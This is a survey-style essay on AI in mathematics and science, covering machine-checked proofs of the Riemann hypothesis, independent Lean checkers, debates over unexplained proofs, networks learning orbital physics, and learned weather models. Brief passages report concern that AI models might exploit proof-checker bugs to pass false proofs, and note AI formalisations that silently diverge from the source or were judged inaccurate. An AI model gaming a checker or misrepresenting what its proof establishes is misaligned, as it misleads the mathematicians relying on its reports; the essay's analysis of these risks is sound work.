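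The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug that let through the same expression Lean's kernel failed to check. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, cites this as a reason not to rely on second checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through, and he compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only for it to break down along with the first. But de Moura points out that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. The copy that accepted the proof was a week old. Paulson's objection is stronger when checkers share a design, as with lean4lean, another checker, which copied Lean's method for nested definitions and had the same bug.

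### Checkers with proofs of their own

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why Lean's developers wanted something stronger. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people worried that a model might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen any model try this without being asked, but he still set out to make a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker, con-leche, and its proof under his supervision.

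The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Some assumption of consistency is unavoidable because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The assurance is not complete. It depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, and on Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a running program and could have bugs. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug.

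For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers worked on a 62-gigabyte exported file that records the proof's logical steps. Unlike the original source, this file cannot run hidden code that interferes with the checking. Con-leche accepted its 1.47 million declarations in three and a quarter minutes, and nanoda took 28 minutes. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had at first given no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's definitions. A newer version of con-leche supported it, and by the next day con-ron had checked the proof as well.

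Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which could be grounds for doubt. But other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean before con-leche existed, and both programs accepted the proof. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can also repeat con-leche's check. Few long proofs by people have their logic checked as thoroughly, though there could still be an error if several programs with different authors all missed it.

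### When the code and the paper disagree

When a proof comes with both a paper and Lean code, the code can be right even if the paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code might think the original argument was sound. An AI system that keeps revising its code until it compiles will tend to replace any step that is wrong.

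Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a certain solution using m + 4 derivatives of a given function. The Lean version uses m + 5, so its result is weaker.

The difference comes from a sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, a point at distance k from the centre contributes about 1/k³. The number of points at that distance is roughly proportional to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The paper's version of the step therefore looks sound, but Lean has not checked it. The Lean proof instead uses the extra derivative to make the contributions shrink as 1/k⁴. For the fluid's pressure, the Lean code also proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method.

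Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They object to using the code as a certificate for the paper's argument. Their objection therefore has no bearing on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge released no long paper that could differ from his code. The objection will matter if someone writes a readable version of the proof, because the existing Lean code will not guarantee that the explanation is right.

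Translating a whole text faithfully is harder than finding some proof of a given theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Hales (2026) lists this among the year's milestones in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. But Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and judged that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized". Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

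### Can an algorithm translate all mathematical prose?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, even if it could solve the halting problem. In their example, they define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation, p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0, has no solution in natural numbers. They then set r = 1/(n + 1) and assert that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

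The algebra is trivial, but r might not exist. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would set n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would accept the proof.

With nine or more unknowns, such equations can encode computer programs. For any chosen program, there is an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Then r exists only if the program runs forever on some input. A device that solved the halting problem could test the inputs one at a time, but if the program halted on all of them, the search would never end.

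This theorem is narrower than the claim about translation. It shows that no algorithm can always determine whether a description picks out a number n, but a translator does not have to determine this. The translator can write "if such an n exists, then …", or mark the existence of n as still to be proved. Either version makes the author's hidden assumption explicit. Bastounis and colleagues require the translator to refuse whenever n does not exist, so it must judge whether the text's assumptions are true as well as translate them. If human reasoning is computable, people cannot do this in every case either. The Meta project is better evidence of how unreliable translation was in practice.

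### Must anyone understand the proof?

De Toffoli and Duede think machine certification leaves out what makes proof special. In principle, a reader can work through an ordinary proof and see that the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs in this way.

People who run con-leche on their own computers don't have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word, although they still rely on the hardware and on a checker that someone else made. Mathematicians also rely on one another when a human proof is very long. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and hardly anyone could claim to have checked it all. So the need to trust something does not by itself disqualify the Riemann proof.

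The case for intelligible proofs is stronger when it concerns the ideas in them. The philosopher Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that mathematicians would lose a great deal if an oracle told them which conjectures were true. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) summarises his view as the claim that a proof contains far more knowledge than its theorem. Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law, for example, also shows how the periods of planets would change under other laws of force. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis covers Dirichlet L-functions, but it does not show whether the same ideas would work for the L-functions of elliptic curves.

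People can use a theorem even if nobody understands its proof. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that tries a series of whole numbers, called bases, and is certain to be correct if the Riemann hypothesis extends to Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, trying the bases up to 2(ln n)² is enough to identify any composite number n. For a 100-digit n, that is at most about 106,000 bases. Faster tests exist, but number theorists have proved many other results that depend on this assumption, and a machine-checked proof of it would establish them all unconditionally.

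Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A checked proof meets that standard, and an explanation can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in the proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) accepts that a Lean check can be a reason to believe a theorem, but argues that a machine's proof becomes mathematics only once people have extracted its content, criticised it and made it part of what they understand. The two sides can therefore agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true but disagree about how much work remains.

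### Explaining and digesting proofs

In August 2026 Terence Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he argues that solving a problem should mean more than producing a correct proof. Someone also has to explain the proof clearly, other mathematicians have to digest it, and it should eventually enter the standard theory and its textbooks. AI speeds up finding and checking proofs, so unexplained ones will accumulate. Tao complains that referees do much of the work that comes after this voluntarily and largely without credit, although the whole field depends on it.

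*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports Tao's proposal that mathematicians should treat a proof as "incomplete" if nobody can explain it well, even when a computer has checked every step. He would not publish a result until its authors could give a clear talk on it to experts. "Incomplete" describes the Riemann proof better than "empty", because it does not suggest that the theorem might be false. Journals that followed this rule would also give people a reason to explain their proofs.

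AI might help with the explanation, but Tao finds that current systems often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. He also thinks a text can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down.

AI proofs may be hard to follow partly because they use unfamiliar methods. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results that AI systems use to prove Euclid's propositions with the results that Euclid's text cites. The AI proofs were more likely to differ from Euclid's when the proposition needed a more complex proof. If research mathematics follows the same pattern, readers will be least able to rely on familiar methods when a proof is complex and they need that help most.

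A readable proof could also come from a different approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo that takes one, though Masullo says it is far from ready.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof supposes that some maps need a fifth colour and considers one with as few countries as possible. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, which leaves one for it.

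Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to check that no such map could contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could read through and check the whole computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, and that accepting it brought a kind of experiment into mathematics. Wittgenstein had already stressed that people must be able to recognise a proof and reproduce it. But mathematicians had also missed a mistake in a proof they could read. They accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the same theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error.

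In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues shortened the computer proof of the four-colour theorem by reducing the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. That formal proof came 29 years after Appel and Haken's, while the same kind of checking was done for the Riemann hypothesis in a day. Anyone who accepts the Appel–Haken result has at least as much reason to accept Alpöge's.

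The precedent is less encouraging about understanding. Appel and Haken explained their strategy from the start and left only the cases to the computer, yet decades later the known proofs still relied on computers for those cases. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, considers computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems, but *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* notes that the journal requires referees to check the human part in the usual way. The human part reduces the problem to one a computer can handle. Alpöge's proof came without a readable argument like this, so readers have to work out the strategy as well as follow the details.

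Shortening the code would help only to a limited extent. Hales describes a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that was pruned from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The same proportional cut would still leave the Riemann proof with nearly seven million lines.

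## Experiments on whether networks learn physical laws

A proof checker can confirm that Kepler's third law follows from Newton's law of gravitation, but finding a law of gravitation in the first place requires observations. A network trained to predict planetary positions starts, as Kepler did, from records of past positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used 10 million simulated solar systems to test whether such training also leads to Newton's law. Their network predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its predictions did not fit any recognisable law of gravity.

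### A transformer trained on orbits

Each simulated system had one star and up to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. They recorded positions at regular intervals, a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. On new systems the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values. For predictions one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

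They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task, to output the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For the first test they used the planets of the real solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded positions. The network's forces at the other positions were poor. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which averages the known forces in the two most similar situations. It did well, so 1% of the forces was enough for a learner that already described the planets in Newton's terms.

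The second test used 10,000 simulated systems and only the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues took 1,000 of the network's predictions at a time and had a program search for a formula that linked them to the masses and the distance. Five samples gave five formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The first ignores distance and can only vary between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true pull on a planet is about 20,000 times stronger in the smallest orbits in the data than in the largest. The same search found Newton's law all five times with the simple comparison method.

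The formulas probably disagree because no simple formula described the network's predictions, not because the network contained five laws of gravity. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and the search, which could use sines and cosines, always returns its best attempt.

The second test was also hard for reasons that have little to do with Newton's law. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not infer the mass from the positions. The forces also ranged over a factor of about two billion, and training that minimises squared error mostly reduces errors in the largest ones. Vafa and colleagues eased the first problem by supplying two true forces from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion, and the search returned a force that shrinks exponentially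 with distance. The solar-system test is cleaner evidence because they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, but it covers only eight orbits.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also designed a broader test, the inductive bias probe. It measures whether a network generalises in line with a given world model, which describes the states a system can be in and the rules that govern them. The probe uses the network's predictions from very little data to identify the generalisations the network tends to make.

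Their simplest example is a lattice, a line of five positions. A sequence of moves starts at position 1, and each move goes left, goes right or stays put. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and label 100 sequences according to where they end.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on these examples.
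3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Do this for 100 random sets of labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

If the network generalises by position, it makes the same prediction for "right" and "right, right, left". The score for *respecting* states measures how often the predictions for such pairs agree. The predictions for "right" and "right, right" should agree only about half the time, like two coin flips, and the score for *distinguishing* states falls if they agree more often. The probe needs both scores because a network that always outputs 0 respects states perfectly but distinguishes none. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

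| Network | Lattice: respects | Lattice: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, before training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The trained networks' top choices were always legal moves on the lattice and almost always legal in Othello, a two-player game played with black and white tiles on a 64-square board. Yet the networks' scores were well below 1. In Othello, the state is the whole board, and training on records of games did not change the transformer's score for respecting boards but lowered its other score.

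One reason may be that different boards can allow the same moves. A network needs only the list of legal moves to name one. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 when the legal moves differed.

The transformer had still learned a good deal about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to determine which colour had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer of the same design that had not been trained on games. The Othello probe used only 100 labelled examples at a time, all from rearrangements of one opening. A network can therefore score low on the probe and still have information about the board, because the score measures whether it generalises by board when it has little data.

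For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and the labels were weighted sums of these quantities. The network often gave similar predictions for planets in very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were similar.

### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the network's data was represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, here 768, that start out random. The lists for neighbouring bins, about two million kilometres apart, are therefore no more alike at first than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

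Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well the network had learned this. They looked for the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that came closest to each bin's true coordinate. The best one had an R² of 0.86, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, farther than Saturn is from the Sun. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot compute r, let alone 1/r².

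The argument is not conclusive, because the network predicted positions extremely well and so must have had finer information in some form that a weighted sum does not capture. But a poor map would make it harder to learn from a few examples how force varies with distance. Finer bins also need more data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a simple back-and-forth motion, doubling the number of bins took about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

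Liu and colleagues first gave the network the coordinates themselves instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network took its own predictions as input, until the planet fell into the star or flew away. They then added random noise to the positions the network saw in training, so that it learned to correct slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every size of training set.

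At this point the network had learned Kepler's account of the orbits. It received up to 100 past positions, and weighted sums of its internal activity gave the ellipse's direction and the lengths of its two axes with an R² of about 0.998. The R² for the force was only about 0.9. The third change cut the network's memory to two positions. The R² for the force then rose to 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse measurements fell to about 0.9.

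### How much physics the changes supply

Newton's mechanics needs exactly two positions. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to add something very close to a(Δt)², so it is not surprising that a probe finds the force.

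The short memory restricts the network to a planet's current position and velocity. This builds in part of Newton's mechanics, but the network still had to learn from the data that the pull points towards the star and falls off as the square of the distance. The probe does not show that the network found a general rule. The training orbits covered distances from 0.1 to 3.6 units, and a network can match the true force closely in that range and still be wrong at 10 units.

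Liu and colleagues' task was also easier because every orbit was around a star of the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied, and a heavier star pulls harder, so the same two positions can lead to different third positions. A six-month interval is also too long for the formula above, since a planet at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun completes about three revolutions in that time. Liu and colleagues have therefore shown that a transformer can learn to compute gravitational force, but not that their changes would have fixed the original network. A linear probe also shows only that someone can read a quantity off a network's activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use it on a new task.

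The first two changes assume very little about physics. In most physical systems, nearby places are alike and a small error in the input should not ruin a prediction. Limiting the memory to two positions is a more specific assumption, and Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew the form of Newton's equations. The network with the long memory made smaller errors, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than working from two points. A researcher who did not know Newton's laws and picked the most accurate network would therefore have kept Kepler's model.

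In many physical theories the present state determines what happens next, which is a general reason to prefer a short memory. But that preference can mislead when part of the state is hidden, as the star's mass would be. The abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that without such biases a physical law is "impossible to learn". This goes beyond the evidence, which comes from transformers trained on perfect ellipses. Kepler's laws describe those orbits exactly, so a network could predict them without learning a force. Learning a force would be more useful for predicting planets that disturb one another's orbits.

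Poor predictive accuracy can also be misleading, because a network that makes large errors may still follow the right physical law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) studied networks that generate video of moving objects. Removing some small added components from one network made its error 4.5 times larger, mostly because the object moved as if it were 10% shorter. But the object's motion still passed all three levels of the paper's tests for the right physical law.

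Probes for force or for the axes of an ellipse work only when researchers know what to look for. That is harder to know for Walrus, a network trained to simulate fluids and other continuous materials. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald separated the activity in one of Walrus's layers into more than 20,000 features. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, and picked out features using a measure of how much the fluid swirls. Some features played similar roles in different flows, but only intermittently, and they did not match the standard ways of breaking down a flow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave open how much of this is due to their method, which may have split up the physics inside Walrus badly, and how much is due to the physics itself, which may be unfamiliar.

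### Systems built to output equations

Symbolic regression avoids this problem because its output is a formula. A typical program starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best without being too long, and changes and combines those to make new ones. Given the periods 6.28, 50.3 and 170 for orbits of size 1, 4 and 9, it might first try a straight line, which misses the third period, and later reach 6.28a^1.5, which fits all three. Anyone can read the formula and test it on an orbit of size 100. Like Kepler's own law, though, the formula only summarizes the data. It does not explain why the power is 1.5, whereas the derivation from Newton's law does.

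The number of possible formulas grows very fast with the number of variables, so searching directly for one that describes a whole solar system is impractical. One solution is to train a network and then search for a formula that describes one part of it. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) used networks that compute a "message" for each pair of bodies and pool the messages that reach each body. The messages correspond to forces, and pooling corresponds to adding forces.

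In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues trained a network of this kind on 30 years of the motions of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They then applied symbolic regression to the part that computed the forces, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation along with the masses of the bodies. As Vafa and colleagues point out, the design of the network already included Newton's laws of motion. The network therefore had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance, but not that forces between bodies explain their motion. The method is useful to a scientist who trusts the framework and lacks one formula in it, but the result is weaker evidence that a network could arrive at the framework itself.

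### Agents in worlds with altered laws

Newton's law is in language models' training data, so asking a model to rediscover it would mostly test recall. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) warns that familiar equations inflate scores, and *PhysGym* (2025) varies how much background knowledge the model receives. Other researchers change the laws and let a language-model agent run experiments in a simulation.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered laws from 12 areas of physics, for example by changing the power of distance in the law of gravitation. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the structure of published formulas from 118 research problems. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 22 stranger worlds, with features such as invisible particles and forces that change over time. *Can LLMs Uncover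 Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asked them only to explore.

| Test | What the agent knows at the start | Best agent | Laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Which law to find, and the other laws at work | GPT-5, without code | 76%, or 40% in the hardest group |
| Huang and colleagues | The variables and the scientific setting | GPT-6 | 42% |
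| Wiemann and colleagues | That the laws may be unfamiliar | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% in one attempt, 50% in five |
| Yang and colleagues | No task and no hint | GPT-6 Astra | 17% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests use different worlds and standards, but the tests show that the best agents can find unpublished laws. Memory does not explain GPT-6's result. For 46 of Huang and colleagues' problems, none of the 14 models could reproduce the published formula without seeing data, yet GPT-6 found the complete altered law in 39% of them. Memory helped more with the familiar part of a law. In a problem that altered the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a substance, all 14 models found the textbook form but none found the whole altered law.

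Agents can also predict well without the right law, as the orbit network did. In Wiemann and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but solved fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. They suspect GPT-5.5 settled on a formula early and then adjusted the constants. In a nuclear physics problem from Huang and colleagues, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist. Zheng and colleagues found that access to Python raised the score of a weaker model, GPT-4.1, from 6% to 19%, but slightly lowered that of the stronger o4-mini. They attribute such drops to agents starting to fit a formula before exploring enough.

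Yang and colleagues' test also requires the agent to notice anomalies. In one room, a force drives a red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for a while. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash both saw the ball start moving again by itself. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned collision test, timed the delay and found the rule, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its plan.

GPT-6 Astra usually failed because it stopped too soon. In 41 of its 42 runs the experiments supported everything it reported, but only eight of the reports gave the complete law. It used about 40 turns on average, whether the limit was 100 or 500. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs instead of seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

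Some failures come from the way agents organise their work. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined failed attempts by a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In about a quarter of them, the agent recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. More often it made claims that its data did not support, or considered too few alternatives. Yu and colleagues then had agents record each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and compare several candidates before choosing one. This raised accuracy on Zheng and colleagues' tasks by up to a fifth over the best competing method, without changing the models' weights.

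### From small orbit models to frontier models

Vafa and colleagues knew everything that their orbit network had trained on, so their experiment is good evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind the data or doing well on other tasks that depend on that law. This finding applies most directly to networks that learn only from measurements or simulations, as many scientific emulators do.

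The orbit network cannot show whether a frontier model has learned Newton's law, because frontier models have been trained on text containing the formula, its derivation and many worked problems. They may still fail to recognise when the law applies. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with the size of the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

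The pattern could be found from the known numbers. In the published example, multiplying each of two known numbers by the squared distance from the sun gives nearly the same result (0.02118 and 0.02119), as an inverse-square law requires. The models evidently did not apply this law, though all of them could have stated it. But the test covered only five simulated systems, and the prompt asked for hundreds of numbers written out as text, which is a poor way to use a model that can write a program.

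An agent that can run Python does not need to have the law in its weights. It can write a candidate law as code, test it against the data and revise it. Other people can then read the result and test it far outside the range of the experiments. The agent could also train a network on orbits and apply symbolic regression to it, as Lemos and colleagues did. For such an agent, the correctness of the law it writes down matters more than whether a probe can find the force in its internal activity.

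The tests with altered laws measure this directly, but they leave out much of experimental science. Wiemann and colleagues note that their worlds have few particles and no instrument error except a little random noise. In a laboratory, an odd result may come from a badly calibrated detector, and nobody has the hidden formula to check the answer against.

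## Learned models and AI agents in working science

Scientists already use two kinds of AI system on problems where nobody yet knows the answer: emulators, such as learned weather models, and language-model agents, which read papers, calculate, and propose hypotheses and experiments. Emulators have the longer record, and their hardest tests have been in weather forecasting.

### How a learned weather model works

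A conventional weather forecast is a simulation that starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and solves the equations of fluid motion step by step. Simplified rules stand in for anything smaller than the grid, such as a single cloud. A learned model keeps the steps but drops the equations. It computes

state at time t + Δt = N(state at time t),

where N is a neural network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Running the network again on its own output extends the forecast, so ten days at six-hour steps take 40 runs. Once trained, such a model is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional one.

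*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google model that tracks 84 quantities at each of about a million grid points, or 87 million numbers per state. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Forty years of ERA5 at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 states. The starting state for each new forecast also comes from a physics-based system, usually the one at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Learned models therefore depend on physics-based modelling for their inputs and have not replaced it.

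Early learned weather models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize its average error, which favors forecasts that average the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 44°C, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 40°C, which will not happen. On a map, the same averaging turns one storm with two possible paths into two weaker storms.

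Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts, and many of them train on a score that rewards a spread matching the actual uncertainty. The score is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts, and lower is better. If the outcome could be either 36°C or 44°C, one forecast of each scores 4 − 4 = 0 in both cases, while two forecasts of 40°C score 4 − 0 = 4.

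### Current skill and record-breaking weather

Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext Cyclones with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the leading system of its kind. The learned model scored better on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length they tested. Its seven-day forecasts were about as good as ECMWF forecasts made 30 hours later. Its five-day forecasts of tropical cyclones misplaced the storm by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's.

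Researchers outside Google have found a similar lead for FGN, a related Google model. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts by the probability they gave to the place where each storm went. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. The peak winds it forecast were still too weak, a common fault in models trained on coarse data, which smooth out a storm's core.

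WeatherNext Cyclones largely avoids this fault because it also trains on the measured tracks and winds of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. In three-day forecasts, its average wind error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American hurricane model with a much finer grid. Physics-based models still help. At long range, an average of several existing models predicted wind speeds better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, and combining the two worked better than the average alone at every range up to five days.

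Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because a learned model might do well only on weather like that in its training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three learned models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model. But those models gave single forecasts. In the example above, if the local record is 42°C, a perfect forecast of the average never predicts a record, and it is 4°C too low every time one occurs. We should therefore expect some underestimation even from a model that has learned the weather perfectly.

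Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison using ensemble forecasts over land for 2022. They scored the forecasts for false alarms as well as missed records. Two days ahead, four learned models had errors 18–34% lower than those of ECMWF's ensemble for record heat and 34–41% lower for record cold. At ten days, their errors for record heat were only 2–10% lower. For wind at the record threshold, three of the models did better than ECMWF's ensemble and the smallest model did worse.

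The gains on heat came mostly from avoiding false alarms. ECMWF's two-day forecasts gave heat far beyond the old record a probability about eight times too high. Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better overall, but 18% worse on the 28 occasions when such heat occurred. A forecaster more concerned about false alarms could reasonably prefer a different system from one more concerned about misses. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the same pattern among single forecasts, and traces most of the disagreement in the literature to scores that penalise misses and false alarms differently.

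The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses instead of ERA5, three of the four learned models generally lost their advantage at the record threshold for heat, though they mostly regained it for more extreme heat. Weather stations provide a more independent check. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that station measurements confirm the learned models' lead on extreme heat.

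### Cyclones stronger than any in training

A local record may not be new to a model trained on global data, since 42 degrees may be unheard of in one city but ordinary in another. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore removed every state with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a control training set by removing the same amount of data but keeping the strong storms. They trained five models on each of these two training sets and three others, then tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms.

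Models trained on the strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. Models trained without those storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. Yet the model scored as well as the control on ordinary weather, so the usual measures did not reveal this failure.

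Strong storms outside the tropics, whose winds arise from different processes, remained in the training data with pressures just as low, but they did not help. When Sun and colleagues removed only the western Pacific's strong cyclones from the training data, the model could still forecast many intense ones there, apparently from what it had learned in other oceans. Such transfer may also explain some of the success on local records.

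Sun and colleagues also checked the physics inside the predicted storms. Above the surface layer, the inward push of pressure on the air in a cyclone nearly balances the outward effects of its motion:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

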